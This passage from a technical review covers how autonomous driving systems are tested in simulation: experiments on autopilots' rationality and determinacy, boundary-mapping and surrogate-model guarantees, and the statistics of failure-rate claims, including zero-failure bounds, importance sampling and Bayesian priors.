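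In every test the ego vehicle had to give way. A car with priority approached the point where their paths met, driving at the speed limit, and a stationary car stood on the ego vehicle's route beyond that point. The ego vehicle could wait or go first. Going first is safe if

*x*ₐ ≥ *T* × *v* and *x*_f ≥ *B*,

where *x*ₐ is the approaching car's distance from the conflict point, *v* the speed limit, *T* the time the ego vehicle needs to get there while accelerating, *x*_f the distance from the conflict point to the stationary car, and *B* the distance the ego vehicle then needs to stop.

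Increasing either distance can only make the task easier, because every safe way of going first remains safe. If an autopilot gets through with distances of 30 and 15 metres, it should also get through with 40 and 20. Li and colleagues fixed the ego vehicle's starting position and speed, varied the two distances around their minimum values, and looked for failures in cases easier than one the autopilot had passed.

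They sorted the failures into several types, which the table shortens to one word each:

- **Borderline:** a safety failure near the point where the right choice changes from waiting to going.
- **Irrational:** a safety failure in an easier case than one the autopilot passed.
- **Overcautious:** waiting despite having enough room to go.
- **Stuck** or **unsafe:** failing at every combination of distances from a given starting state, either by not making progress or by violating safety.

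Percentages are shares of the test cases, and "2 of 4" means two of four starting states.

| Autopilot | Merge with yield sign | Lane change | Junction with yield signs | Junction with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Borderline 0.8%, overcautious 12.7% | Borderline 29.4%, irrational 3.9% | Borderline 55.4% | Borderline 27.9% |
| Autoware | Borderline 18.0% | Stuck 4 of 4 | Borderline 61.2% | Borderline 16.7% |
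| Carla | Borderline 9.0% | Borderline 17.5%, stuck 2 of 4 | Borderline 47.5% | Stuck 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | Borderline 31.5% | Borderline 10.5% | Borderline 58.1% | Unsafe 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | Borderline 5.1%, irrational 1.7% | Borderline 12.5%, irrational 3.8% | Borderline 65.5% | Borderline 6.7% |
| MILE | Borderline 9.5% | Stuck 2 of 2 | Borderline 60.3% | Borderline 16.0%, irrational 7.3% |
| Transfuser | Borderline 6.8%, irrational 4.2% | Stuck 2 of 2 | Borderline 71.5% | Stuck 2 of 2 |
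| LMDrive | Borderline 2.5%, irrational 4.9% | Stuck 2 of 2 | Unsafe 2 of 2 | Unsafe 2 of 2 |

The LMDrive results at junctions are uncertain. The paper's text describes the vehicle leaving its planned route at both kinds of junction, and mentions safety failures from only one of the two starting states at yield signs.

Borderline failures were the most common. Often the autopilot overestimated its ability to reach the conflict point before the other car, like the planner in the example that starts to overtake at 32 metres. Because the researchers concentrated their tests around the limit, even a share of 71.5% is a poor guide to how often these systems would fail in ordinary traffic. A search for corner cases would probably find such failures too.

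Irrational failures were rarer, but they undermine the practice of testing only the hardest cases. Apollo and all four AI systems had them, making five of the eight autopilots. The other three had none, which is weak evidence that they are rational. At traffic lights, for example, LGSVL failed from every starting state, so it could not have failed an easier case than one it passed.

Some results changed even though nothing relevant to the driving task had changed. In earlier work, the same researchers found that an autopilot could pass a test and then fail it after they rotated the whole layout on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged. LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting was safe, but the second car should make no difference to a vehicle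 that can merge ahead of the first.

### Starting in the middle of a passed run

Suppose an ADS brakes safely from 108 km/h for a stationary obstacle. Partway through the run, it is driving at 99 km/h, closer to the obstacle. Li and colleagues call an autopilot determinate if it continues in the same way when a test starts from a state in the middle of a passed run. If the ADS is determinate, the run also counts as a passed test of braking from 99 km/h at that distance. A determinate autopilot may still choose between manoeuvres, as long as it carries out its choice consistently.

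Constant braking meets this condition. At 6 m/s², a vehicle needs 75 metres to stop from 108 km/h and 63 metres from 99 km/h. The 12-metre difference is the distance it covers while slowing from 108 to 99 km/h, so it makes no difference where the test starts.

Only LGSVL braked consistently in this sense. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when the test started at 99 km/h than when it had already slowed to 99 km/h from 108 km/h. For Autoware the difference was 22.1 metres. A tester who relied on the run from 108 km/h would therefore have underestimated the distance both autopilots need to stop when starting at 99 km/h.

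None of the eight autopilots accelerated consistently. In one test, the Carla autopilot started 11.05 metres before the conflict point at 5 m/s. The car with priority was 27.6 metres away, and a stationary car stood 12.6 metres beyond the conflict point. Carla got through safely. After the first 2.7 metres it had reached 6.3 m/s, and the car with priority was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test with these values, Carla accelerated less and hit the car with priority.

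In the simulation steps described earlier, the ego vehicle's next state depends only on the current positions and speeds. An autopilot that worked this way would be determinate, so these systems must depend on something more. A likely candidate is memory, such as the previous plan or recent sensor data, which a new run starts without. Some of the inconsistency may come from starting a vehicle at 99 km/h with no history, which never happens on a road. Simulated tests routinely start this way, so their results may not apply to a vehicle that reaches the same position and speed after an hour of driving.

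Even an identical test can end differently when repeated, partly because simulators add random variation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes tests of 14 driving skills that run each case three times for this reason. Three passes are still modest evidence, since an ADS that fails a scenario one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing it three times in a row.

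### From open autopilots to deployed vehicles

Li and colleagues conclude that it currently seems impossible to obtain the guarantees a driving system needs unless developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate. They put the required reliability at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of operation. They argue that simple braking and acceleration can be made determinate if the software calculates each step from the current state with a fixed rule. They find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end AI system.

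Such a design would need far fewer tests. In the give-way scenarios, passing the hardest solvable case would show that the vehicle could also pass all the easier ones with the same starting state. If braking and acceleration also varied steadily with speed, tests at a few starting speeds would cover the speeds in between.

It is unclear how far these results apply to robotaxis. The Carla and LGSVL autopilots come with simulators, and the four AI systems are research models. Apollo is the closest to a commercial product, since Baidu also runs a robotaxi service, but the open version may differ from the software in Baidu's vehicles. Deployed systems may also have safety layers that catch irrational decisions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that companies disclose little about how they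 test, so outsiders can't easily check for these differences.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also warn that failures can occur in routine driving. They cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is consistent with deployed systems sometimes failing easy cases, but even perfectly rational systems would have most of their crashes in ordinary conditions, because most driving takes place in them.

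The experiments therefore show that rationality is not a safe default assumption, especially for end-to-end systems, though they don't show that deployed vehicles are irrational. A developer can check for rationality with little effort by rerunning passed tests with more room, or from a point halfway through. Any argument that relies on testing the hardest cases should include the results.

### Estimating the result between tests

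A tester can estimate the result of an untested scenario, and track how uncertain the estimate is, instead of assuming that the scenario has the same result as its neighbour. Tu and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called GUARD, which divides a logical scenario into regions marked safe, unsafe and unknown.

GUARD uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the safety margin of an untested scenario from the results of similar ones. Each prediction consists of a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the tested scenarios. If the ADS has to keep a distance of at least γ, the estimated probability of a pass is

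Φ((μ − γ) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a required distance of 1 metre, a prediction of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the probability is 98%. If the prediction is only 1.2 metres, it is 66%. Tu and colleagues marked a scenario as safe or unsafe if the corresponding probability was at least 70%, so the second scenario would be unknown.

The first 200 of GUARD's 1,000 runs went to the scenarios with the most uncertain predictions. After that, each run went to the scenario with the highest value of

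0.5σ − |μ − γ|.

This favours scenarios whose outcome is uncertain or close to the boundary between pass and fail. In the example, the first scenario has a value of −0.75 and the second has 0.05, so GUARD would run the second.

On the ten five-parameter scenarios described earlier, GUARD marked 94% of the space as safe or unsafe. It identified 59% of the region where the planner failed, compared with 25% for the coarse grid and 24% for pairwise testing. Of the region it marked as safe, 5.9% was unsafe, compared with 19% for the grid and 18% for pairwise testing.

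This was a clear improvement, but the averages imply that GUARD still marked roughly a quarter of the failing region as safe. Raising the 70% threshold would change some of these errors to "unknown". The maps also help compare software versions. When the researchers made the planner more aggressive, the region marked as unsafe grew from 18.5% to 24.0%, and they could pick concrete scenarios in which only the new version failed.

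Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the safety margin to vary smoothly. Their evaluation probably made this requirement look easier to meet than it is. It got its correct answers by interpolating between grid points, which turns any sudden drop into a slope and hides any failure region that lies entirely between the points. The isolated failures that Li and colleagues later found in easy cases are the kind that a smooth model is most likely to miss.

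### Guarantees that allow some failures

Another approach is to prove that ADS failures are improbable, rather than that they never happen. *GAS* (2022) argues that proving the ADS never fails is impossible or impractical when the output of perception and control is uncertain. It replaces the complete vehicle system with a surrogate model, in this case a polynomial formula.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, derived a guarantee from such a model in three steps:

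1. Run random concrete scenarios and train a small neural network to predict the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and the other road user.
2. Measure λ, the largest error of the network over *K* random runs.
3. Use a verification program to prove that the network's prediction minus λ is at least 0.1 metres for every combination of parameters.

The third step is possible because the network is small and its formula is known, unlike the complete ADS and simulator. The guarantee then follows from a theorem about random samples. If

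*K* ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1),

then with confidence 1 − η, the error exceeds λ in at most a share ε of all scenarios. For ε = 1% and η = 0.1%, this takes 1,582 runs. The result is a statement such as "with 99.9% confidence, the ADS avoids a collision in at least 99% of runs of this braking scenario".

Li, Qin and colleagues applied the method to LAV, the third-ranked system on the CARLA Leaderboard at the time. They varied the weather and the movements of the other road user in ten cases, and the proof succeeded in three: one with emergency braking and two in which the vehicle followed a pedestrian. A failed proof doesn't mean the vehicle would crash. In the other braking case, the verification program's worst predicted distance was still 5.5 metres, but the network's error could reach 6.9 metres.

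One of the successful proofs depended on removing a single run. LAV sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason, and it did so once in 3,000 runs of one pedestrian scenario. The researchers discarded that run and retrained the network, and λ fell from 13.4 to 0.7 metres. The guarantee therefore applies to a version of LAV that doesn't stop at random. Stopping doesn't endanger the pedestrian ahead, but it might endanger someone behind. Random stops also violate the method's assumption that the parameters fully determine each run.

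The group's later method, *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024), splits the scenario space when a proof fails and tries again on each half. The researchers tested it on InterFuser, and in one braking case, restricting the analysis to scenarios with a higher sun reduced λ from 8.2 to 1.3 metres. By examining large errors, they also found faults that would score well on a collision check, such as stopping for a red light that was still far away or did not exist.

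If no run fails but the proof doesn't succeed, QuantiVA gives a weaker verdict based on the runs alone. The researchers checked both verdicts with an evolutionary search limited to 14 days. It found no failures in the cases with the stronger verdict. In a pedestrian case with the weaker verdict, it found six among 3,150 scenarios, all outside the part of the space where the proof had succeeded. The six failures are consistent with the verdict, because a 99% guarantee allows them.

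### What a 1% allowance means on the road

The 99% refers to scenarios drawn at random from the ranges the tester chose, with one version of the software in one simulator. QuantiVA samples these ranges evenly, but the conditions within them are not equally common in real traffic. If failures are concentrated in conditions that occur every evening, such as a low sun and a damp road, they could occupy 1% of the tested space but occur in far more than 1% of real braking events. The 99.9% is the confidence in the sampling procedure and does not make the ADS any safer.

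Even if the scenarios followed the operational distribution, a failure rate of 1% would be far too high. If a vehicle encountered this kind of emergency braking once every 100 hours, it would fail once every 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That is 10,000 times the rate that Li and colleagues consider acceptable for the whole system.

Bringing this scenario alone down to 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would require an ε of one in a million, and the formula then requires about 15.8 million runs. QuantiVA's random runs averaged 2.34 minutes each, so doing that many one after another would take 70 years. Parallel computing could shorten this, but the guarantee would still cover only one logical scenario, and a new version of the software would need a new guarantee.

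## How many runs a claim about failure rates needs

A release decision depends on how often the ADS will fail in use. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring this with the probability of failure per scenario (pfs), which is the chance that the ADS fails in a scenario drawn at random from the operational distribution. In symbols,

pfs = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*,

where *x* is a concrete scenario, *I*(*x*) is 1 if the ADS fails in it and 0 if it passes, and *Op*(*x*) is how often it occurs in real driving. A scenario that the ADS always fails adds little to the pfs if it almost never occurs. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor wants to count. A pfs for near misses can't stand in for one for fatal crashes, which are far rarer.

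### When every run passes

Suppose the pfs is *p*. One random run then passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a pfs of 1%, 100 runs have a 37% chance of all passing, and 300 runs have a 5% chance. A tester who sees 300 passes and no failures can therefore rule out a pfs of 1% or more with 95% confidence. Setting the probability to 5% gives the general rule:

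(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The same arithmetic gave the number of samples needed to notice an unseen category.

Claiming a pfs below 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 runs without a failure, and claiming one below 1 in 100 million requires about 300 million. At 2.34 minutes per run, the average for QuantiVA, one computer would finish 2,995 runs in five days but would take 1,300 years to finish 300 million. With 10,000 computers, the 300 million runs would take seven weeks.

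A developer who ran 10,000 cut-ins and saw no failures can claim that the probability of failure per cut-in is below about 1 in 3,300, if the runs were random draws from the cut-ins that occur in traffic. For a vehicle that meets one cut-in per hour, a failure rate at that limit would still mean about one failure every 3,300 hours.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true pfs were at or above the bound, at most one campaign in 20 would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that the pfs is below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester knew beforehand.

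A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. If the true pfs is half the bound, the ADS has only a 22% chance of passing all the runs. It needs to be about 4.3 times better than the bound for an even chance, and ten times better for a 74% chance. A tester can plan for a few failures instead, at the cost of more runs:

| Failures seen | Runs needed to claim a pfs below 1 in 1,000 |
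|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who sees a failure at run 2,900 and only then decides to continue to 4,700 has had two chances to succeed, so the confidence is lower than 95%.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula requires independent runs. If the 10,000 cut-ins consist of 100 different situations, each repeated 100 times with tiny changes, the repeats will mostly have the same result. The campaign then provides little more evidence than 100 runs, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%. Runs on a regular grid aren't random draws either, even if they cover the space well.

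The runs also have to follow the operational distribution. Suppose 10% of real cut-ins happen in the rain at night, but only 2% of the tested ones do. If the ADS fails only in those conditions, it fails five times as often on the road as in the tests, and the 10,000 passes support a bound of only 1 in 670. In general, each kind of scenario has a ratio of its frequency on the road to its frequency in the tests, and the bound weakens by the largest of these ratios. If the tests leave out a kind of scenario, its ratio is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

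Nobody knows the operational distribution exactly. Zhao and colleagues point out that it also changes over time, for example when a city builds new roads or closes a lane for roadworks. A failure-rate bound that was correct at release can therefore become wrong even if the vehicle stays the same.

Finally, the software must stay the same throughout the runs. A repair can introduce new faults, so strictly, the count restarts at zero with every version. Testing version after version until one passes is also misleading. If 20 successive versions all have a pfs of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one completes 2,995 fresh runs without a failure is 64%. Rerunning the same scenarios after a repair is even more misleading, because the engineers have adjusted the software to pass them.

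Software reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures observed over time as software is repaired, then extrapolate it, so that earlier versions count as evidence about the latest one. Zhao and colleagues warn that these models can occasionally be seriously wrong even for a system on which they usually work, and are especially unreliable for software that rarely fails.

### From distances to scenarios

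The best-known calculations of this kind used distance. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), took the US rates for human drivers in 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to support different claims with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
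| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, and no such event occurred during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

If each mile counts as one scenario, the 275 million figure is the zero-failure bound again, 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The often-quoted 11 billion miles is the distance a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers, a much more demanding claim. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer vehicle about 99. The difference is 25 deaths, and a count of about 99 typically varies by 10 through chance alone. If the vehicle were only 5% safer, the same test would take 215 billion miles.

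A test fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release.

A German calculation, also published in 2016, arrived at 6.6 billion kilometres for a system that drives only on motorways. It started from a rate of one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres on German motorways. Over ten times that distance, a system about twice as safe as human drivers would be expected to have about five fatal accidents, and would have a 50% chance of demonstrating, at a 5% error level, that it is safer. The same claim takes only 2.1 billion kilometres for all German roads, because fatal accidents are about three times as frequent per kilometre there as on motorways.

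Waymo, which operates robotaxis in several US cities, had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June 2026. This is close to 275 million, but that figure assumes that no fatal crash occurred and that the system never changed, whereas Waymo has changed its software and hardware over the years. At the rate of 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reported in March, 11 billion miles would take 53 years. For the less severe outcome of reported injuries, the fleet has already passed the 161 million miles in the table. In its March analysis of 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same conditions.

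These miles became available only after the vehicles were on the road. Before release, a developer has to rely mainly on simulation, and dividing a drive into scenarios does not reduce the amount of driving to be simulated. Li and colleagues consider a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour necessary. An hour contains 120 scenarios of 30 seconds, so the pfs has to be below 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹, and the formula requires 36 billion runs. With 3-second scenarios, it requires 360 billion. Both come to 300 million hours of driving. Scenario-based testing saves time only if the tester skips some of those hours, which requires a reason to believe that nothing would have gone wrong in them.

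Amersbach and Winner, in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019), converted the required test distance into a number of scenarios and compared it with the number a developer could feasibly simulate. Under their assumptions, the required number was about ten times larger. They thought combining this approach with other ways of reducing the work could close the gap, but noted that there were no representative scenario catalogues or good enough sensor simulation models.

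Simulated mileage now looks large enough to close the gap between the miles driven and the miles needed. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* puts Waymo's total at more than 20 billion simulated miles, almost twice the 11 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated and almost five times the German distance. That total is probably out of date, because the article pairs it with 20 million real miles, less than a tenth of what the fleet has now driven. In a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026), the company refers only to "billions of miles in virtual worlds".

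But such a total combines many software versions. If a developer spread 20 billion miles evenly over 120 versions, each would have about 170 million, fewer than even the 275 million failure-free miles needed. The total also leaves out how many miles followed the operational distribution, how many were repeats of the same difficult situations, and how many ended in failure. A developer would have to publish these details for one version before anyone could turn that version's simulated miles into a bound on the pfs.

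### How unlisted scenarios can dominate the total

Testers usually run scenarios category by category instead of drawing them from the whole operational distribution. They can still calculate a pfs if they know how common each category is. Zhao and colleagues write it as a weighted sum,

pfs = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of real scenarios that belong to category *i* and *p*ᵢ is the pfs within that category. The shares have to add up to 1, which is true only if the categories include everything that can happen. Hauer and colleagues note that it is always possible to find a new type of scenario, so the sum should have another term:

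pfs = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ + *u* × *p*ᵤ,

where *u* is the share of scenarios that fit none of the listed categories and *p*ᵤ is the pfs within that share. In an imaginary motorway system, the numbers might look like this:

| Category | Share of scenarios | pfs within the category | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 80% | 1 in 10 million | 0.08 per million |
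| Changing lanes and merging | 15% | 1 in 1 million | 0.15 per million |
| Cut-ins | 4.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.49 per million |
| Unlisted | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 per million |
| **Total** | 100% | | **10.72 per million** |

The unlisted scenarios make up 0.1% of the driving but 93% of the failures. If engineers eliminated every failure in the three listed categories, the total would fall by only 7%. The 1% failure rate for unlisted scenarios is a guess, but the rate could plausibly be far higher there than elsewhere, because nobody designed or tested the ADS for those situations.

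A tester who knows nothing about *p*ᵤ has to allow that it could be 1, which means the pfs could be as high as *u* even if the vehicle never fails in the listed categories. To claim a pfs below 1 in 100 million without any assumption about *p*ᵤ, the tester has to show that unlisted scenarios make up less than 1 in 100 million of real driving. By the zero-failure formula, this takes 300 million fresh samples from real traffic that all fit the list, the same as the number of runs the tester hoped to avoid by using categories. If the tester can justify assuming that *p*ᵤ is at most 1 in 100, about 3 million such samples are enough to show that the unlisted contribution is below that level. The estimates of the unseen share described earlier provide a value for *u*, but recordings of human traffic contain no information about *p*ᵤ.

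Coverage of 100% does not give a failure rate, because the coverage calculation leaves out the weighted sum's shares *w*ᵢ, failure rates *p*ᵢ and unlisted share *u*. One passed run per cell is enough for a score of 100%, but a single pass excludes only a pfs above 95% in that cell, because an ADS that fails 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing once. Two systems could pass the same tests and get the same score even if one fails a thousand times as often on the road.

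### Sampling dangerous scenarios more often

Importance sampling, the method for rare failures mentioned earlier, can produce an estimate from far fewer runs. For the cut-in, it could work as follows:

1. Estimate how often each kind of cut-in occurs in traffic. Suppose 1 in 1,000 has a very short gap.
2. Choose a different distribution for the tests. Here, half of the runs have a very short gap.
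3. Give each kind of run a weight, which is its share of real traffic divided by its share of the tests.
4. Run the tests, add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs.

With 1,000 runs, the result might be:

| | Very short gap | Any other gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cut-ins | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of test runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Runs | 500 | 500 |
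| Failures | 50 | 0 |

The ADS failed 50 of the 1,000 runs (5%), but each failure counts for only 0.002, so the estimated pfs is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the tester repeated the campaign, is about 14% of that value. With ordinary random sampling, 1,000 runs would probably contain no failures, and the same precision would take about 526,000 runs, roughly 500 times as many as importance sampling needs in this example.

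The method works only if the tester knows, or can approximate, the probability of choosing each test scenario. An evolutionary search usually doesn't provide this probability, so the tester can't simply reweight the crashes it finds. Some methods instead use an initial batch of runs to adjust the test distribution. They estimate which parameter values are common among the dangerous runs, draw more scenarios with those values, and repeat this a few times before the final count. The tester can then calculate the weights because the final distribution is known.

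The variance of the result can grow exponentially with the number of variables, because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each variable whose frequencies the tester has changed. Suppose a variable has two equally common values in traffic, and the tester uses one of them in 75% of runs. If the variable has no effect on failures, this change multiplies the average squared weight by 4/3. With 64 such variables, the factor is about 100 million. A few runs with very large weights then determine the estimate, and the speed-up disappears.

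In 2023, Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had largely avoided this problem. They trained the cars around the test vehicle to drive normally most of the time and to act dangerously only when a crash was possible, so few decisions needed a correction. They estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic. A 100,000-fold speed-up would reduce 11 billion miles to 110,000.

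Speed-ups like these depend on failures occurring where the tester expects them. In the cut-in example, suppose the ADS also occasionally misses a distant motorcycle, and so fails in 1 of every 10,000 cut-ins with a longer gap. Almost all cut-ins have a longer gap, so this fault doubles the true pfs to 2 in 10,000. But the campaign included only 500 such runs, so it had a 95% chance of missing the fault. If it did, the tester would report a pfs of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 14%, and the error range would fall far short of the true value.

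If one of the 500 runs revealed the fault, that failure would have a weight of 1.998, and the estimate would rise to 21 in 10,000, about ten times too high. The average estimate over many campaigns would be correct, but most individual estimates would be too low, and a developer runs only one campaign.

The same campaign is also worse than ordinary testing at ruling out unexpected faults, because importance sampling improves the estimate for known dangers by using fewer runs on everything else. After 500 passes, the pfs for longer gaps could still be as high as 0.6%. If all 1,000 runs had followed the operational distribution, about 999 would have had longer gaps, and no failures among them would have lowered that limit to 0.3%.

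If the test distribution gives some scenarios a probability of zero, even a billion runs won't reveal failures there. The weight formula would divide by zero for those scenarios, but the program never computes those weights because it never draws the scenarios. The results can still look stable. For example, a campaign that includes only dry roads would have the same estimate and standard error whether the ADS handles rain well or crashes every time. A common precaution is to draw some of the runs from the ordinary operational distribution, which limits how large the weights can become.

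### Very low failure rates

Zhao and colleagues write that testing alone cannot demonstrate ultra-high dependability in software, citing Littlewood and Strigini's classic 1993 paper on validating such software.

A short calculation shows the difficulty from a different angle than the zero-failure bound. Suppose that before testing, the assessor considers every pfs between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *n* passes and no failures, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next *m* runs will also pass:

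(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After a number of test runs without a failure, the assessor should expect only about an even chance of getting through the same number again without one. After 10,000 passed cut-ins, for example, the chance of passing another 10,000 is about one half, and the chance of passing another million is about 1%. A large fleet could meet a million cut-ins in days. To expect even a 50% chance of 300 million hours without a failure, the assessor would first need to see about 300 million hours without one.

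Powerful simulators reduce the time such a test takes. If 10,000 computers each simulated traffic at ten times real speed, they would complete 300 million hours in 125 days. In 1993, nobody could have tested a driving system on that scale. But the operational distribution would have to be accurate enough to include hazards that occur once in many millions of hours, and few recordings of traffic are long enough to show how common these hazards are. Simulator bias, the difference between the true failure rates in the simulator and on the road, would also have to be smaller than the tiny failure rate being tested.

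The assumption that every pfs is equally likely is also arbitrary, and most engineers would consider it too pessimistic. A team that has built a system carefully has some reason to expect a low failure rate before the first run. With a more favourable starting assumption, Bayes' rule gives a better result after the same tests, but a team could get almost any answer by choosing a convenient assumption.

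Conservative Bayesian inference limits the assessor's freedom to choose a starting distribution. The assessor states only what the prior evidence supports, for example "we are 90% confident that the pfs is at most 1 in a billion". Many starting distributions fit this statement, so the method applies Bayes' rule to all of them and reports the least favourable result.

Let *c* be the prior confidence that the pfs is at most ε, and let *P* be the higher limit that the assessor wants to claim. The least favourable distribution puts the whole of *c* exactly at ε, because an even lower pfs would make the passes more likely and so strengthen the case. It puts the remaining 1 − *c* just above *P*, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. After *n* passes and no failures, the confidence that the pfs is at most *P* is then at least

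*c*(1 − ε)^*n* / [*c*(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *P*)^*n*].

With ε at 1 in a billion and *P* at 1 in 100 million, reaching 95% takes the following number of runs:

| Prior confidence that the pfs is at most 1 in a billion | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million |
| 80% | 173 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The zero-failure bound requires 300 million runs for the corresponding claim, although its 95% means something different. Good prior evidence can therefore remove the need for most of the testing, but weak evidence doesn't reduce it at all. In the last row, the prior evidence already establishes the claim, so the assessor doesn't need the tests.

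The result depends on whether the prior confidence is justified. If a team states a prior confidence of 90% but its evidence supports only 50%, it will claim 95% confidence after 83 million passes when it can justify only 68%. A small campaign can't correct this mistake, since 10,000 passes would raise a team's confidence only from 90% to 90.0008%.

Prior evidence could come, for example, from the record of an earlier version or from a proof about a separate emergency-braking system. The earlier record is relevant only if the new version is no worse, and the proof covers only the part of the system it describes. Somebody also has to turn this evidence into a number such as "90% confident of at most 1 in a billion". Zhao and colleagues say that how to find suitable prior evidence for autonomous vehicles and turn it into such a number is an open problem, and that the answer depends on the case.

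## Dividing a fixed budget between ordinary driving and corner cases

A developer who cannot complete 300 million random runs has to decide how to divide the available computing time between random runs, which support a claim about the failure rate, and searches for corner cases.

### What uses up the budget

Developers publish little about what their simulated tests cost. Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, noted that quantitative cost analysis had played only a minor role in the field. They estimated the cost of obtaining scenarios, but not of simulating them, at €90 for a labelled 10-second scenario recorded by drone, €240 with roadside sensors and €740 with the sensors of a test vehicle. They extracted 13,599 scenarios from drone recordings of German junctions. At those rates, a set of that size would cost €1.2 million by drone and €10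 million by test vehicle. The set covered an estimated 82% of a space with only two parameters, the road users' entry and exit speeds.

Generated scenarios are cheaper than recorded ones, but some are invalid, so someone has to check them. Glasmacher and colleagues conclude that generated scenarios can replace only part of the recorded data.

The reported time for one QuantiVA simulation run is 2.34 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 runs would take one computer about 16 days, or 100 computers about four hours. Object-level runs are usually faster because they need no camera images.

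Some runs also fail to produce a usable test. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requested 360 runs from DriveArena, a simulator in which a neural network generates the camera images. Of the 180 runs meant to last 5 seconds, 174 finished, but only 130 of the 180 meant to last 7.5 seconds did. In one group of 15 runs, the driving software never responded, yet a tester who counted requests would have recorded 15 tests of it.

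Repeating scenarios also uses up much of the budget. If every scenario is run three times, 10,000 runs cover only 3,333 scenarios, and a scenario that fails one time in ten has to be run 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. It makes more sense to repeat only the scenarios that the ADS barely passed.

Each software change requires a new set of runs. A team that releases a version every week and tests each one with 10,000 runs needs 520,000 runs a year.

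### A model of testing and repair

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares testing methods by how reliable the software is after engineers have repaired the faults the tests found. Zhao and colleagues apply its model to driving.

Suppose an ADS has a single failure region, and a random scenario falls in it with probability *q*. If any of *t* random runs hits the region, engineers repair the fault and the pfs drops to zero. Otherwise it stays at *q*. The expected pfs afterwards is therefore

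*q*(1 − *q*)^*t*.

Now suppose the tester divides the scenarios into *n* categories and gives category *i* a fixed number of runs, *t*ᵢ. If one run in that category finds the fault with probability *d*ᵢ, the expected pfs is

*q* × (1 − *d*₁)^*t*₁ × (1 − *d*₂)^*t*₂ × … × (1 − *d*ₙ)^*t*ₙ.

If a fault has *q* = 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing it, so on average they leave 37% of its risk. The same budget could instead be split into 100 runs in each of 100 categories. If the whole fault lies in one category, each run there has a chance of finding it equal to *q* divided by that category's share of driving.

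Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 random runs, and only during cut-ins with a very short gap, which make up 0.1% of driving. Each run of such a cut-in then has a 10% chance of finding the fault, and the chance that a hundred of them all miss it is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. A random sample of 10,000 runs would include only about ten of these cut-ins.

But the fault could be in a category that makes up half of driving, such as following another vehicle. Each run in this category has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the fault, so 100 runs leave 98% of the risk. Random testing would give this category about 5,000 runs. The two strategies break even when the category makes up 1% of driving, because both then give it about 100 runs.

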